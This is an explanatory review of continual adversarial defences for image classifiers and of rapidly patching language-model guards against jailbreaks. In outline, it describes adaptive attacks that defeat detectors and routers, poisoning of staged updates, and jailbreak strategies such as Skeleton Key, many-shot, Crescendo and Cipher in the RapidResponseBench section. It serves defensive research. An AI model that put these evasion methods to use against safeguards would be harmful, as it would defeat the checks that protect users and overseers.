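### Four attacks in a row on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, the defender at first knows only ℓ2 attacks, then discovers StAdv warping, ℓ∞ changes and ReColor, in that order. In the first update, fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, it fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%, and accuracy on warped pictures was 61.50% instead of 54.50%.

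In the second update, Dai and colleagues trained the unpenalised model on ℓ∞ attacks alone. Its accuracy on pictures warped by StAdv fell from 54.50% to 11.17%, but its ℓ2 accuracy recovered from 45.45% to 70.53% without any new ℓ2 examples. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks both make small changes to brightness values, while StAdv moves pixels around, so training against one of the first two probably helps against the other. How much a model forgets thus depends on how closely the new attack resembles the old ones.

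After all three updates, the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Update method | Unaltered | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 90.45 | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 |
| Sampled replay | 86.64 | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 |
| Sampled replay, with penalty | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 |
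| Worst-case replay | 83.64 | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 |

Replay contributed more than the penalty did. Compared with newest-only training, sampled replay alone raised union accuracy by about 27 points, and the penalty alone raised it by about 17. The two work well together, although worst-case replay without any penalty did slightly better than the combination.

The penalty made its largest difference before the first update. The starting model trained with the penalty had never trained on a warped picture, yet it classified 48.23% of them correctly, compared with 2.08% for the ordinary starting model. Its union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.27%, compared with 1.24%. Three updates with sampled replay and the penalty raised this only to 34.92%. Three updates with sampled replay alone took the ordinary model from 1.24% to 29.44%, so for this sequence, initial training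 with the penalty helped about as much as patching, before the defender had learned of any new attack. With worst-case replay instead, the ordinary model reached 36.02%.

The penalised model's first update, in which it learned StAdv, cut its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 34.00% to 15.36%. The defender did not yet know about ℓ∞ attacks, so the patch would have passed its tests on known attacks. Anyone who already had an ℓ∞ attack would have found the patched model easier to fool than the original. Replay cannot prevent this, because it protects only against attacks the defender already knows about.

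### What an update costs

The case for fine-tuning depends on training time, and the comparison changes depending on whether one counts only the last update or the total. The table gives both in hours of training on CIFAR-10. The last update is the training still needed once ReColor appears, and the total includes the initial training and all three updates.

| Strategy | Last update | Total | Union accuracy |
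|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replay | 2.34 | 15.69 | 29.44% |
| Sampled replay, with penalty | 3.35 | 26.86 | 34.92% |
| Worst-case replay | 8.45 | 26.75 | 36.02% |
| One retraining, randomly sampled attacks | 13.15 | 13.15 | 30.76% |
| One retraining, worst case | 61.09 | 61.09 | 37.44% |

Dai and colleagues emphasise that their full fine-tuning sequence took 26.86 hours, while worst-case retraining took 61.09. However, retraining with one of the four attacks picked at random for each batch took only 13.15 hours, about half as long as the fine-tuning sequence. Its union accuracy was about four points lower.

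Those retraining figures are for a developer that waits until it knows all four attacks and then trains once. A company with a deployed model cannot wait that long. Dai and colleagues put the total time for retraining after every discovery at 44 hours, against roughly 17 for fine-tuning without the penalty. This comparison favours retraining, because they counted retraining time only up to the best-performing pass but counted fine-tuning time in full.

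The last update matters most for shortening the window of vulnerability. The penalised updates took 3.47, 2.87 and 3.35 hours, and the time did not grow with the number of known attacks. Worst-case updates took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours. The two methods took almost the same total time because the penalty roughly doubled the initial training, from 8.68 hours to 17.17, but that extra time comes before deployment, when nobody is yet exposed. A developer who expects many new attacks therefore has reason to prefer the penalty, while one who expects only two or three could do slightly better with worst-case replay. The exact totals are uncertain because an appendix to the study lists 11.15 hours for the same penalised initial training.

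Longer updates narrowed the accuracy gap between sampled replay with the penalty and worst-case replay. When each update used 25 passes through the training data instead of 10, the two methods reached 36.83% and 36.87%, respectively. With 25 passes, the last update took 7.78 hours for sampled replay with the penalty and 21.44 hours for worst-case replay.

### Other pictures and another order

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNette (larger photographs in ten classes). They also tried introducing the attacks in a different order, with ℓ∞ first, then StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2. The table gives the final union accuracy over the same four attacks, in per cent.

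| Pictures and first attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay, with penalty | Worst-case replay | Worst-case retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |

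The order of the attacks made more difference than the penalty. On CIFAR-10, starting from ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 added almost eight points to plain sampled replay, while the penalty added five and a half in the first order and one in the second. On ImageNette, changing the starting attack added 14 points. A defender can choose which attacks to train against before release, though not the order in which attackers discover new ones. Ideally, the first attack would resemble as many future ones as possible, but Dai and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure resemblance.

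Worst-case retraining won on ImageNette and CIFAR-100 in both orders. On ImageNette with ℓ2 first, it beat the best fine-tuned model by almost 13 points. Fine-tuning won outright only on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ first. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 first, worst-case retraining had the higher union accuracy, which is the relevant measure when an attacker can pick the most effective attack for each picture. Dai and colleagues report that their penalised method beat every form of retraining in that setting, but by average accuracy over the four attacks, where it scored 58.85% against 54.50% for the best alternative.

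The penalty failed most clearly on CIFAR-100. When the model learned ℓ2 attacks first, the penalty reduced union accuracy from 10.57% to 8.11%. The penalised model resisted ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks slightly better than the unpenalised one, but it classified only 10.89% of warped pictures correctly, compared with 19.78% without the penalty. In initial training, the penalty had raised accuracy on unseen warping by 46 points on CIFAR-10 but by only two on CIFAR-100. Dai and colleagues suggest that robustness to several attacks at once is very hard to achieve with 100 classes. Whatever the cause, a defender cannot assume that a penalty tuned on one task will help on another.

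### Cheaper penalties and clean accuracy

Computing the penalty requires a search for the altered image that changes the logits most. A version that takes less computation skips the search, adds random noise to each image and penalises the resulting change in the logits. In initial training, adding this noise penalty to a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks raised its accuracy on warped images from 6.34% to 42.25%, but lowered its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 50.98% to 40.59%.

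That trade is a poor one during an update, when the defender most needs robustness to the attacks it is training on. Dai and colleagues tested both penalties on ImageNette with 144 pairs of initial and new attacks, each time starting from a model trained without any penalty. The noise penalty lowered union accuracy for many pairs, while the searched penalty raised it for most, in one case by 8.66 points. This test is also the best evidence that the penalty helps in fine-tuning itself, because in the main experiment the penalised models were already ahead after initial training.

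Both kinds of penalty usually reduce clean accuracy. In initial training, the searched penalty reduced it from 91.17% to 89.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.75% to 63.53% on CIFAR-100. The noise penalty reduced it more, from 85.53% to 78.04% for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

By the end of the four-attack sequence, however, the penalty no longer explained the drop in clean accuracy. Sampled replay finished with 87.62% clean accuracy with the penalty and 86.64% without it, and worst-case replay finished with 83.64%. The two newest-only models kept more than 90%, but they had lost the most robustness to earlier attacks. A developer who judged an update by clean accuracy and performance on the latest attack would have rated them highly and missed that loss.

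### Replay without the old attacks

All the replay methods above assume that the defender can still run the old attacks on its original training images. In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) considered a defender who has lost access to the earlier data, perhaps because of privacy law, and has only the current model and examples of the new attack. Their method, pseudo-replay, uses the current model as a record of what it has already learned.

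The developer makes two kinds of altered copies from each batch of new adversarial images. The first kind adds random noise and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases the picture, which tends to break up the new attack's pattern. The second blends two pictures in random proportions, between 30:70 and 70:30. The developer runs the old model on both kinds and trains the new model to give similar outputs, while also training it on the new attack in the usual way. An additional loss term keeps the new model's outputs on the attacked pictures close to its outputs on the altered copies. The developer hopes that if the two models give similar outputs on many pictures near the new examples, they will also do so on pictures changed by the old attack, since both attacks start from similar photographs.

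In one CIFAR-10 test, the model first learned to resist projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps to find a change that makes the model misclassify a picture. It then learned to resist the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack behind the panda picture. Ordinary fine-tuning left it with 60.24% accuracy under FGSM but only 17.14% under PGD. Pseudo-replay gave 52.26% under FGSM and 43.00% under PGD, slightly better on PGD than the 42.56% from training on both attacks together. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where, after training on PGD, FGSM and unaltered pictures in sequence, accuracy under PGD was 23.12% with pseudo-replay and 19.50% with ordinary fine-tuning.

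These tests covered a much narrower range than the work of Dai and colleagues. FGSM and PGD search the same ℓ∞ ball, FGSM crudely in one step and PGD more thoroughly, so a model that resisted every change within the ball would resist both. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to defeat the one-step search without making it robust. Zhou and Hua did not test whether pseudo-replay can preserve robustness to pixel changes while a model learns something as different as warping. Vision defenders who have their training images and attack formulas also have little need for pseudo-replay, because they can replay the real attacks. The method would be more useful to defenders who have received a model without its training data.

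Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, also doubt that altered copies of new images can stand in for very different old ones. They argue that the deeper problem is using one set of weights for every attack. They keep a large pretrained network frozen and adapt it to new attacks with a shared pool of small add-on modules. Each new attack gets its own router, a single layer that sets how the modules are combined, so training the newest router doesn't change the earlier ones. The modules do still change, so the developer averages their new weights with saved older ones to limit forgetting.

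Incoming images carry no label showing which attack, if any, altered them, so a separate selector chooses the router. To train the selector without storing old images, Wang and colleagues keep only the mean and covariance of the network's features for each past attack, and draw artificial features from them.

They report that after five attacks in sequence on ImageNet, their system had 70.34% clean accuracy and 68.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 61.01% and 59.41% for an alternative that stores and replays old examples. A loss of less than two points under AutoAttack is remarkably small. In Croce and Hein's tests, one of the strongest ImageNet models fell from 72.8% to 41.7% under ℓ∞ changes half as large. So the attacks on the newer system were probably weaker than those an attacker could design with full knowledge of it, including its selector,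 which is itself a classifier that could be attacked.

The union accuracy reported in their test on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks is also questionable. Union accuracy, the share of pictures classified correctly under all three attacks, was 38.21%, the same as accuracy under ℓ1 alone. The two figures also matched for all six competing methods. If the union figures are right, every picture that survived the ℓ1 attack also survived the other two. More likely, the "union" column repeats each model's lowest accuracy on a single attack, in which case the true union accuracy would be lower.

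*Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also stores statistics instead of images. It describes each past attack with a mixture of several bell curves and generates features from that mixture. According to the *Supplementary Materials for "Robustness Under Data Scarcity"* (2026), these features match real adversarial ones more closely than features generated from a single bell curve. Unlike every other method in this section, the 2026 method does not assume that the defender can produce unlimited examples of the new attack.

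## Can an image defence adapt from only a few adversarial images?

An operator who finds a new attack in the logs may have a few altered pictures and no way to make more. Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used only a few adversarial images for each new attack, usually ten per class. Their method updates the classifier itself, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning does. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the updated classifier labelled between 24.9% and 28.3% of attacked pictures correctly after a sequence of ten attacks, according to the *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”*. The method beat six rivals on every attack, but the classifier also mislabelled half of all unaltered photographs.

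Accuracy was not much lower when the examples of each attack came from only 10 of the 1,000 classes. Over a sequence of five attacks, it ranged from 25.7% to 38.4%, compared with 28.9% to 42.7% in the standard test. The model had evidently learned something about the attacks that also applied to classes it had never seen attacked.

The Continual Adversarial Defense framework (CAD), first published in 2023 and revised in 2025, has the same budget of ten images per class but leaves the original classifier unchanged. It adds a second network, the defence model, which is trained on the attacks, and a small router that sets the weight given to each network's output.

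### How CAD learns an attack

Before release, the developer trains the defence model on a full set of pictures altered by one known attack, PGD. When a new attack appears, the developer collects ten pictures per class altered by that attack, with their correct labels. This comes to 100 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

The defence model gets a new set of output classes for each attack. After PGD it has ten outputs for CIFAR-10, including "dog altered by PGD". The next attack adds another ten, including "dog altered by attack 2", and after eight new attacks there are 90. Any of the dog outputs counts as the answer "dog". An attack can make a dog's features look quite different from those of other dogs, and a separate output lets the model learn the new pattern without making the old output cover it too.

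Ten pictures are few enough for a network to memorise. The initial training therefore includes empty placeholder classes for attacks that do not exist yet. These confine the known classes to part of the embedding space, where the network represents each picture as a list of numbers. A later update mainly has to fit the new attack into the remaining space.

The developer does not keep the old pictures. For each class and attack, CAD stores only a prototype, the average embedding of the K pictures collected:

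p = (1/K) × (sum of φ(x) over the K pictures)

Here φ(x) is the embedding of picture x. During an update, the defence model has to classify both the new pictures and the stored prototypes:

total loss = loss on new pictures + 0.5 × loss on prototypes

A CAD update makes four passes through the new images, which for CIFAR-10 means showing the network 400 images in total. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned with ten passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Building the fix with CAD should therefore take up very little of the window of vulnerability, though someone still has to find and label the new images.

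Finally, the router looks at each incoming picture x and produces two weights:

output(x) = w₁ × f(x) + w₂ × g(x)

where f is the original classifier and g the defence model. The router is a network of only four layers. The designers train it once, on ordinary pictures and copies with random noise added to single points or small blocks, so that it will react to noise in general rather than to one attack. In the standard version of CAD, it never changes after that.

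### What goes wrong without each part

The designers removed the parts one at a time and ran the system through four attacks on CIFAR-10. The first column of figures gives the final average accuracy, in per cent, over all four attacks.

| Version | Attacked pictures | Unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 85.3 | 95.8 |
| No reserved space | 71.8 | 95.8 |
| No prototypes | 78.5 | 95.8 |
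| No router | 85.3 | 55.9 |

Prototypes limit forgetting, but reserving space made the largest difference to robustness, which suggests that fitting a new attack from so few pictures is at least as hard as remembering the old ones. By the end of a longer test with nine attacks in a row, a plain version of the model misclassified more than half of the pictures altered by the first attack and more than half of those altered by the fourth.

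The router preserves accuracy for ordinary users. The defence model was trained on attacked images, and on its own it classifies only 55.9% of unaltered images correctly. With the router, the system comes close to the original classifier's 96.4%.

Removing the router did not change accuracy on attacked pictures at any stage. Unless these figures are for the defence model alone, the router must have detected almost every attacked picture and sent it to the right network. That is surprisingly good for a four-layer network trained on random noise, and it may mean that these attacks were easy to detect.

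### Related attacks and varied ones

On ImageNet-100, CAD was tested against nine attacks in a row. All of them change pixels within the same ℓ∞ limit, and most are variants of PGD. CAD correctly classified between 81.9% and 83.7% of attacked pictures and 88.1% of unaltered ones. The original classifier scored 89.8% on unaltered pictures and almost zero under every attack. On CIFAR-10, CAD scored between 93.4% and 95.4% against the same sequence of attacks.

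Those figures are for each attack just after CAD had learned it, so they do not show how well it still handled earlier attacks. The designers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a more varied sequence, which starts with three ℓ∞ attacks, then moves to attacks that limit the ℓ2 or ℓ1 size of the change, and ends with two that alter only a few pixels. After each update, they averaged the accuracy over all the attacks so far. The average fell from 94.5% to 78.2%, with small recoveries along the way.

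CAD seems to begin forgetting with its first update. After it learned its second attack, SNIM, its average accuracy over PGD and SNIM was 89.1%. In the other CIFAR-10 test, its accuracy on SNIM at the same point was 95.4%. If the two runs are comparable, its accuracy on PGD must have fallen from 94.5% to about 83%, even though PGD and SNIM are closely related attacks.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. A system could score 78% over nine attacks by getting 85% on eight of them and 24% on the ninth, and an attacker would use the ninth. The designers do not report union accuracy for this sequence. The sequence also leaves out warping and recolouring, the attacks that classifiers trained on pixel changes handled worst.

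A version of CAD without the limits on data and memory finished the varied sequence at 95.2%, 17 points ahead of ordinary CAD. It used 1,000 pictures per class for each attack, trained a separate defence model for every attack and retrained the router each time. Because the two versions differ in several ways, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from ordinary CAD having so few examples. Still, a developer who can generate more examples of an attack has good reason to do so.

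### Does the need for patches run out?

CAD improves on some attacks before it has seen them. The designers held back four ℓ∞ attacks and tested CAD on them as it learned others. With PGD alone, its average accuracy on the four was 72%. After four more real attacks it was 77%. To see how far this would go, they repeated the test with a long series of simulated attacks:

| Simulated attacks learned | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
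|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the four unseen attacks | 72% | 80% | 86% | 89% | 89% |

The designers describe the levelling off as saturation and suggest that CAD could eventually resist unseen attacks without further updates. Ending the updates would also stop the number of outputs from growing. Each new attack adds 1,000 outputs on the full ImageNet, and the designers acknowledge that too many outputs reduce accuracy.

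How much the result supports that hope depends on the simulated attacks. The method comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery*, and it works as follows:

1. Run one common attack, such as FGSM, on many pictures and subtract the originals, which leaves only the noise.
2. Fit a bell-curve distribution to the noise, with a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which describes how the pixel changes vary together.
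3. Shift μ and Σ by small random amounts to get a new distribution.
4. Draw noise from it, keep the noise only in certain parts of the picture, such as areas with fine detail, and add it to unaltered photographs.

Each simulated attack is a noise pattern that resembles the noise of one real attack, and none of these steps is designed to make it fool a classifier. Thirty simulated attacks are thirty variations on the same pattern, so the plateau may simply mean that further variations added no new information.

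Wang and colleagues argue that such variations can cover all attacks with the same kind of size limit, because the noise distributions of those attacks are "proximal". But they define two distributions as proximal if some positive number is larger than the distance between them, which is true of any two distributions a finite distance apart. Experiments support the claim better. A detector trained on the simulated noise scored 0.993 at recognising an attack it had not seen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also recognised some attacks produced by image-generating models.

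The four unseen attacks in the CAD test are much more like the attacks CAD trained on. They all belong to the same gradient-based family, have the same pixel limit and target the same classifier. The result therefore shows that a defence can learn a family of attacks well enough to handle new members, but not that new families will stop appearing. On the varied sequence, CAD's average accuracy fell as the number of families grew.

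Patches were useful even within the family. CAD was about 94% accurate on the same four attacks when it learned them from ten real examples per class, compared with 89% at the plateau, so the examples prevented almost half of the remaining successful attacks.

### Attackers who know about the defence

In all of these tests, the attacker knows the original classifier but not the defence model or the router. The attacker creates images to fool the unprotected classifier, and CAD then has to recognise them. The designers consider this assumption practical, and it may be for an attacker who downloads a public model without knowing what a company has added to it. An attacker who obtains a copy of the whole system can do better. Because the two networks and the router are differentiable, that attacker could compute the gradient of the combined output and run PGD on it directly.

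Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), one of the defences that the designers compared with CAD, shows how much this can matter. ADP adds random noise to each picture, then uses a generative model to clean it before classification. In the CAD tests on CIFAR-10, ADP classified between 79% and 85% of attacked pictures correctly. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked ADP with full knowledge of how it works. Its accuracy was 33.7% on the same kind of pictures, with the same limit on pixel changes.

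Croce and colleagues studied nine defences, including ADP, that adjust either the picture or the network for each classification. They found that the original evaluations had overestimated the robustness of all nine. The table shows the accuracy of five of these defences under attack on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| What the defence does | Original claim | Informed attack | Classifier without the defence |
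|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the picture with a generative model (ADP) | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Adjusts the picture until two altered copies give similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Adjusts the picture until a detector finds it normal | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Adjusts the picture to restore its natural structure | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Adds a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |

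The last three defences and one other in the study made an already robust classifier slightly easier to fool. The nine defences took 2 to 518 times as much computation as the classifier alone.

Several of the original tests had the same weakness as the CAD tests: the researchers computed attacks against the undefended classifier and reused those images on the defended one. In some cases, a software default weakened the tests further. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier, so most of the images from attacks on a fairly robust classifier were unaltered.

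To attack defences that use randomness, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradient over many runs. Where a step in a defence had no usable gradient, they substituted a simpler function that had one. An attack on CAD would need neither method, because CAD does not change between updates.

Updating the model on the attacker's own pictures is closer to what CAD does, and it looks harder to attack, because the model that classifies the pictures does not exist until they arrive. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attacks such defences by simulating the update. An attacker who knows the update rule can roughly predict which models it will produce and look for pictures that fool all of them. One such defence, DENT, had appeared to add more than 20 points to the accuracy of robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, but under this attack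 it added less than 3. The paper also found that it did help to retrain the model adversarially on each new batch of pictures, with fresh random choices that the attacker could not know.

### Two ways past a router

If a defence switches between a normal and a protected mode, an attacker who knows how it works can either make the picture look harmless, so that it goes to the unprotected classifier, or let it trigger the protected mode and try to defeat that. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, tested both attacks on their own defence for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to text.

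ATAC makes five copies of each picture by flipping and rotating it, then measures how each change moves CLIP's embedding. The embeddings of attacked pictures tend to move in a consistent direction, while those of unaltered pictures scatter. If the movements agree closely enough, ATAC pushes the embedding back towards where it presumably came from. Across six datasets, the defence averaged 76.7% accuracy under ordinary attacks. An attack that tried to avoid triggering the correction cut this to 24.3%, and one that deliberately triggered the correction and compensated for it cut accuracy to 7.2%. A rival defence fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

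The ordinary tests had already given reason for caution, because ATAC's accuracy over 13 collections was 80.9% on attacked pictures but only 60.2% on unaltered ones. An attack normally pushes a picture directly away from its correct label, and Su and Balogh concluded that their defence was recovering the correct label from that direction. When they raised the pixel limit to half the full brightness range, accuracy on attacked pictures rose again.

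CAD shows a milder version of this pattern. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 82.5% as PGD's pixel limit rose in steps from 4/255 to 16/255. CAD learned each new strength in turn, which must have helped. But a fourfold increase in the limit should reduce accuracy more than that if the attacker is targeting the system, and stronger noise is easier for a router to detect.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that the router would do as well against an informed attacker. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε could build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given a suspicious picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. If the attacker changed the original by at most ε/2, the accepted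 picture is within ε of the original, where the detector should have rejected any picture that would be mislabelled. The search would be far too slow to use, but Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply a classifier far more robust than any known, which suggests that the claims were overstated. Earlier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors, many of which failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

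Newer results are mixed. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack designed for two standard defences cut their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. Both defences clean images with diffusion models, a kind of image generator. TARO's own method also uses diffusion and kept substantially more of its accuracy, though the test used only 64 images at a time. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claims to attackers who work from a substitute model, and leaves attackers who know the defence as an open problem. Wang and colleagues also left adaptive attacks on their few-example method to future work.

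A router can still be worthwhile if the network behind it is itself robust. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) combines an accurate classifier with an adversarially robust one, and a small network sets the mix for each picture, much as in CAD. The combination reached about 92.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 50% under attack. It made 31% fewer errors on unaltered pictures than a single robust model, and gave up 6% of the robustness. This is a useful gain, but 50% is far below the 94% that CAD scored against attackers who did not know about it.

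### How far CAD resembles a guard classifier

Like a language model with a guard, CAD has a fixed main model and a companion that the developer can update separately. The ablation shows the benefit of this layout. The part that learned the attacks did poorly on ordinary images, but the system as a whole still handled them well because most of them never depended on that part.

CAD's router is fixed, and the defence model behind it learns to label attacked pictures correctly. A guard is closer to a router that can be updated but has no defence model behind it. Its task is simpler because it only has to decide whether to block an input, not recover the right answer from a damaged one. However, when a guard mistakes an ordinary request for an attack, the user gets no answer, while CAD's defence model may still correctly label an ordinary picture that the router mistook for an attack.

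*OpenEvoShield* (2026) is a closer comparison because it is a continually updated companion for groups of cooperating AI agents. It detected 61.8% of attacks from four categories that were absent from its training. Attacks carried over from a different kind of task were the hardest to detect, at 52.2%. A companion that kept training on new data, but had no separate test for unfamiliar behaviour, detected 19.3%. False alarms rose from 3.5% to 4.8% over the deployment. As with CAD, continual training alone gave little protection against attacks that differed from earlier ones.

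Collecting examples from outside also gives attackers a way to influence the next update. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes attacks on networks that learn in stages. The attacker slightly alters some training pictures at one stage so that the network performs badly at a later one. On CIFAR-10, the attacks altered on average fewer than half of the 5,000 pictures in a stage, and the changes would be hard for a person to see. CAD trains on only ten pictures per class, so a few planted ones would make up a much larger share of its data, but a person could check all 100 pictures by hand.

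The assumption that the attacker does not know the defence is harder to justify for a hosted language model than for an image classifier. A user whose prompt is blocked can often tell, reword it and try again, learning about the guard without seeing its weights. CAD's accuracy figures do not measure how well a defence holds up against such repeated attempts, because the attackers in its tests never get a second try.

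## Can a few observed jailbreaks teach a guard to block the whole class?

CAD learned from ten altered pictures per class, and the pictures it later had to classify came from the same attack algorithm. A developer who finds a jailbreak in the logs may have only one transcript, and the next user can reword it. Peng and colleagues tested whether a guard could learn from one example to block the jailbreak's whole class. In their experiments it mostly could, if later attacks were variations on the one it had seen. Other studies suggest that the protection extends much less reliably to jailbreaks that work differently.

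### The benchmark

The RapidResponseBench test uses six jailbreak strategies, each in two versions. The developer sees examples of only the first version. The second represents a known jailbreak that an attacker has modified.

| Strategy | How it works, in outline | What differs in the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies | Further disguises the wording |
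| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task, such as completing some code | Uses a different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to relax its own rules | Adds a further instruction |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which a model complies | Uses more dialogues |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

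Peng and colleagues produced the examples by running every strategy on 100 harmful requests. They used another 100 requests to test the same version of each strategy and a further 100 to test the variant. No request appears in more than one set, so a guard cannot pass by memorising requests.

The system under attack used an input guard, Llama Guard 2, to screen each prompt and a language model to answer the prompts the guard let through. The researchers tried three language models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so they left it out for that model.

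To see how each patch affected ordinary users, they also measured how often the system refused prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated the tests with different numbers of examples per strategy, including 1, 5 and 25.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

A single transcript is a poor training set. If the only example is a request for malware inside a short story, a guard trained on it might learn to block malware, short stories, or that story's opening sentence. Proliferation avoids this problem by generating examples that keep the wrapper (here, the short story) and change the request.

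In the benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to write new jailbreaks. Each time, it receives one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes a prompt that applies the same method to that request. Peng and colleagues gave it only one jailbreak at a time because they assumed that a developer could not sort incoming attacks by type.

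With one observed jailbreak per strategy and no proliferation, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the same versions and the unseen variants. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers kept every training set the same size by repeating the original examples when there were fewer variants, so the improvement came from more varied examples and can't be explained by extra training alone.

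Using a more capable proliferation model helped less. Switching from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though some of the models in between did not follow the trend. The other defences improved little.

Many of the attempts went wrong. One was meant to request bomb instructions but asked how to make an emergency warning device from household items. Peng and colleagues seem to have kept such failures, because the final training sets contained about 1,000 jailbreaks per strategy. If so, the guard was trained to block some harmless prompts. It still performed well, which suggests that a fair number of these mistakes did little damage, at least when the wrapper around the harmless request still looked like a jailbreak.

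### Why the five defences differed

The researchers gave the same proliferated jailbreaks to five defences.

Guard fine-tuning did best. The developer mixes the jailbreaks with an equal number of WildChat prompts and trains a small set of added weights on them in one pass, leaving the rest of the guard unchanged. The guard scores each prompt and blocks those above a threshold. After training, the developer resets the threshold so that the system refuses the same share of harmless training prompts as before. The guard therefore cannot improve simply by blocking more of everything.

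With one example per strategy, this cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same versions and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Of every 1,000 attacks that used to work, about 4 of the first kind and 64 of the second would still get through. The patch clearly generalized beyond its examples, but the share of these attacks that still worked was 16 times as large after a modest change to the attack.

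Text patterns were nearly as effective as fine-tuning on the familiar versions. A single example per strategy was enough to reduce attack success more than fifteenfold. But text patterns lost much more of their effect on the variants than fine-tuning did, probably because a message in a new code may share no words with the old one for a pattern to match.

The embedding classifier also did much worse on variants. It draws a single flat boundary between the embeddings of jailbreaks and those of harmless prompts, and a patch changes only that boundary. If the embedding model represents an encoded message much like any other string of odd characters, no boundary will separate the two. Fine-tuning a guard can change how it represents the prompt as well as the boundary, and the guard starts from a model that its developers had already trained to recognise harmful content.

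The few-shot guard, which is given known jailbreaks as examples instead of being trained on them, had its performance drop less on the variants than text patterns and embeddings did, presumably because a language model can recognize a similar method even when the wording differs. But it gets at most five examples at a time, so generating a thousand more can help only by supplying a closer match, whereas a fine-tuned guard learns from all of them.

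The defensive suffix reminds the target model of its principles instead of trying to detect the jailbreak. A language model writes a short reminder, tests whether it stops a known attack without making the target refuse a harmless prompt, and revises it up to five times. The system then attaches the suffix written for the most similar known attack. Without proliferation, this defence stopped more attacks than fine-tuning or text patterns, but it barely improved with more examples and ended up behind fine-tuning. It sometimes did better on the variants than on the originals. A reminder to consider whether a request is ethical does not depend much on how the attacker has disguised the request, which would explain both the small improvement and the results on variants.

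All these rates are averages, but an attacker can choose the strategy that works best. The 1.3% figure for fine-tuning covers up to twelve tests per model, one for each version of each strategy. If eleven had a success rate of zero, the twelfth could be almost 16% with the same average. An equivalent of union accuracy would count a harmful request as blocked only if every strategy failed to get an answer.

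### Refusals of harmless prompts

All five patches raised the refusal rate on WildChat, but Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, which is encouraging because a guard that learned to block everything unusual would also have scored well against the attacks.

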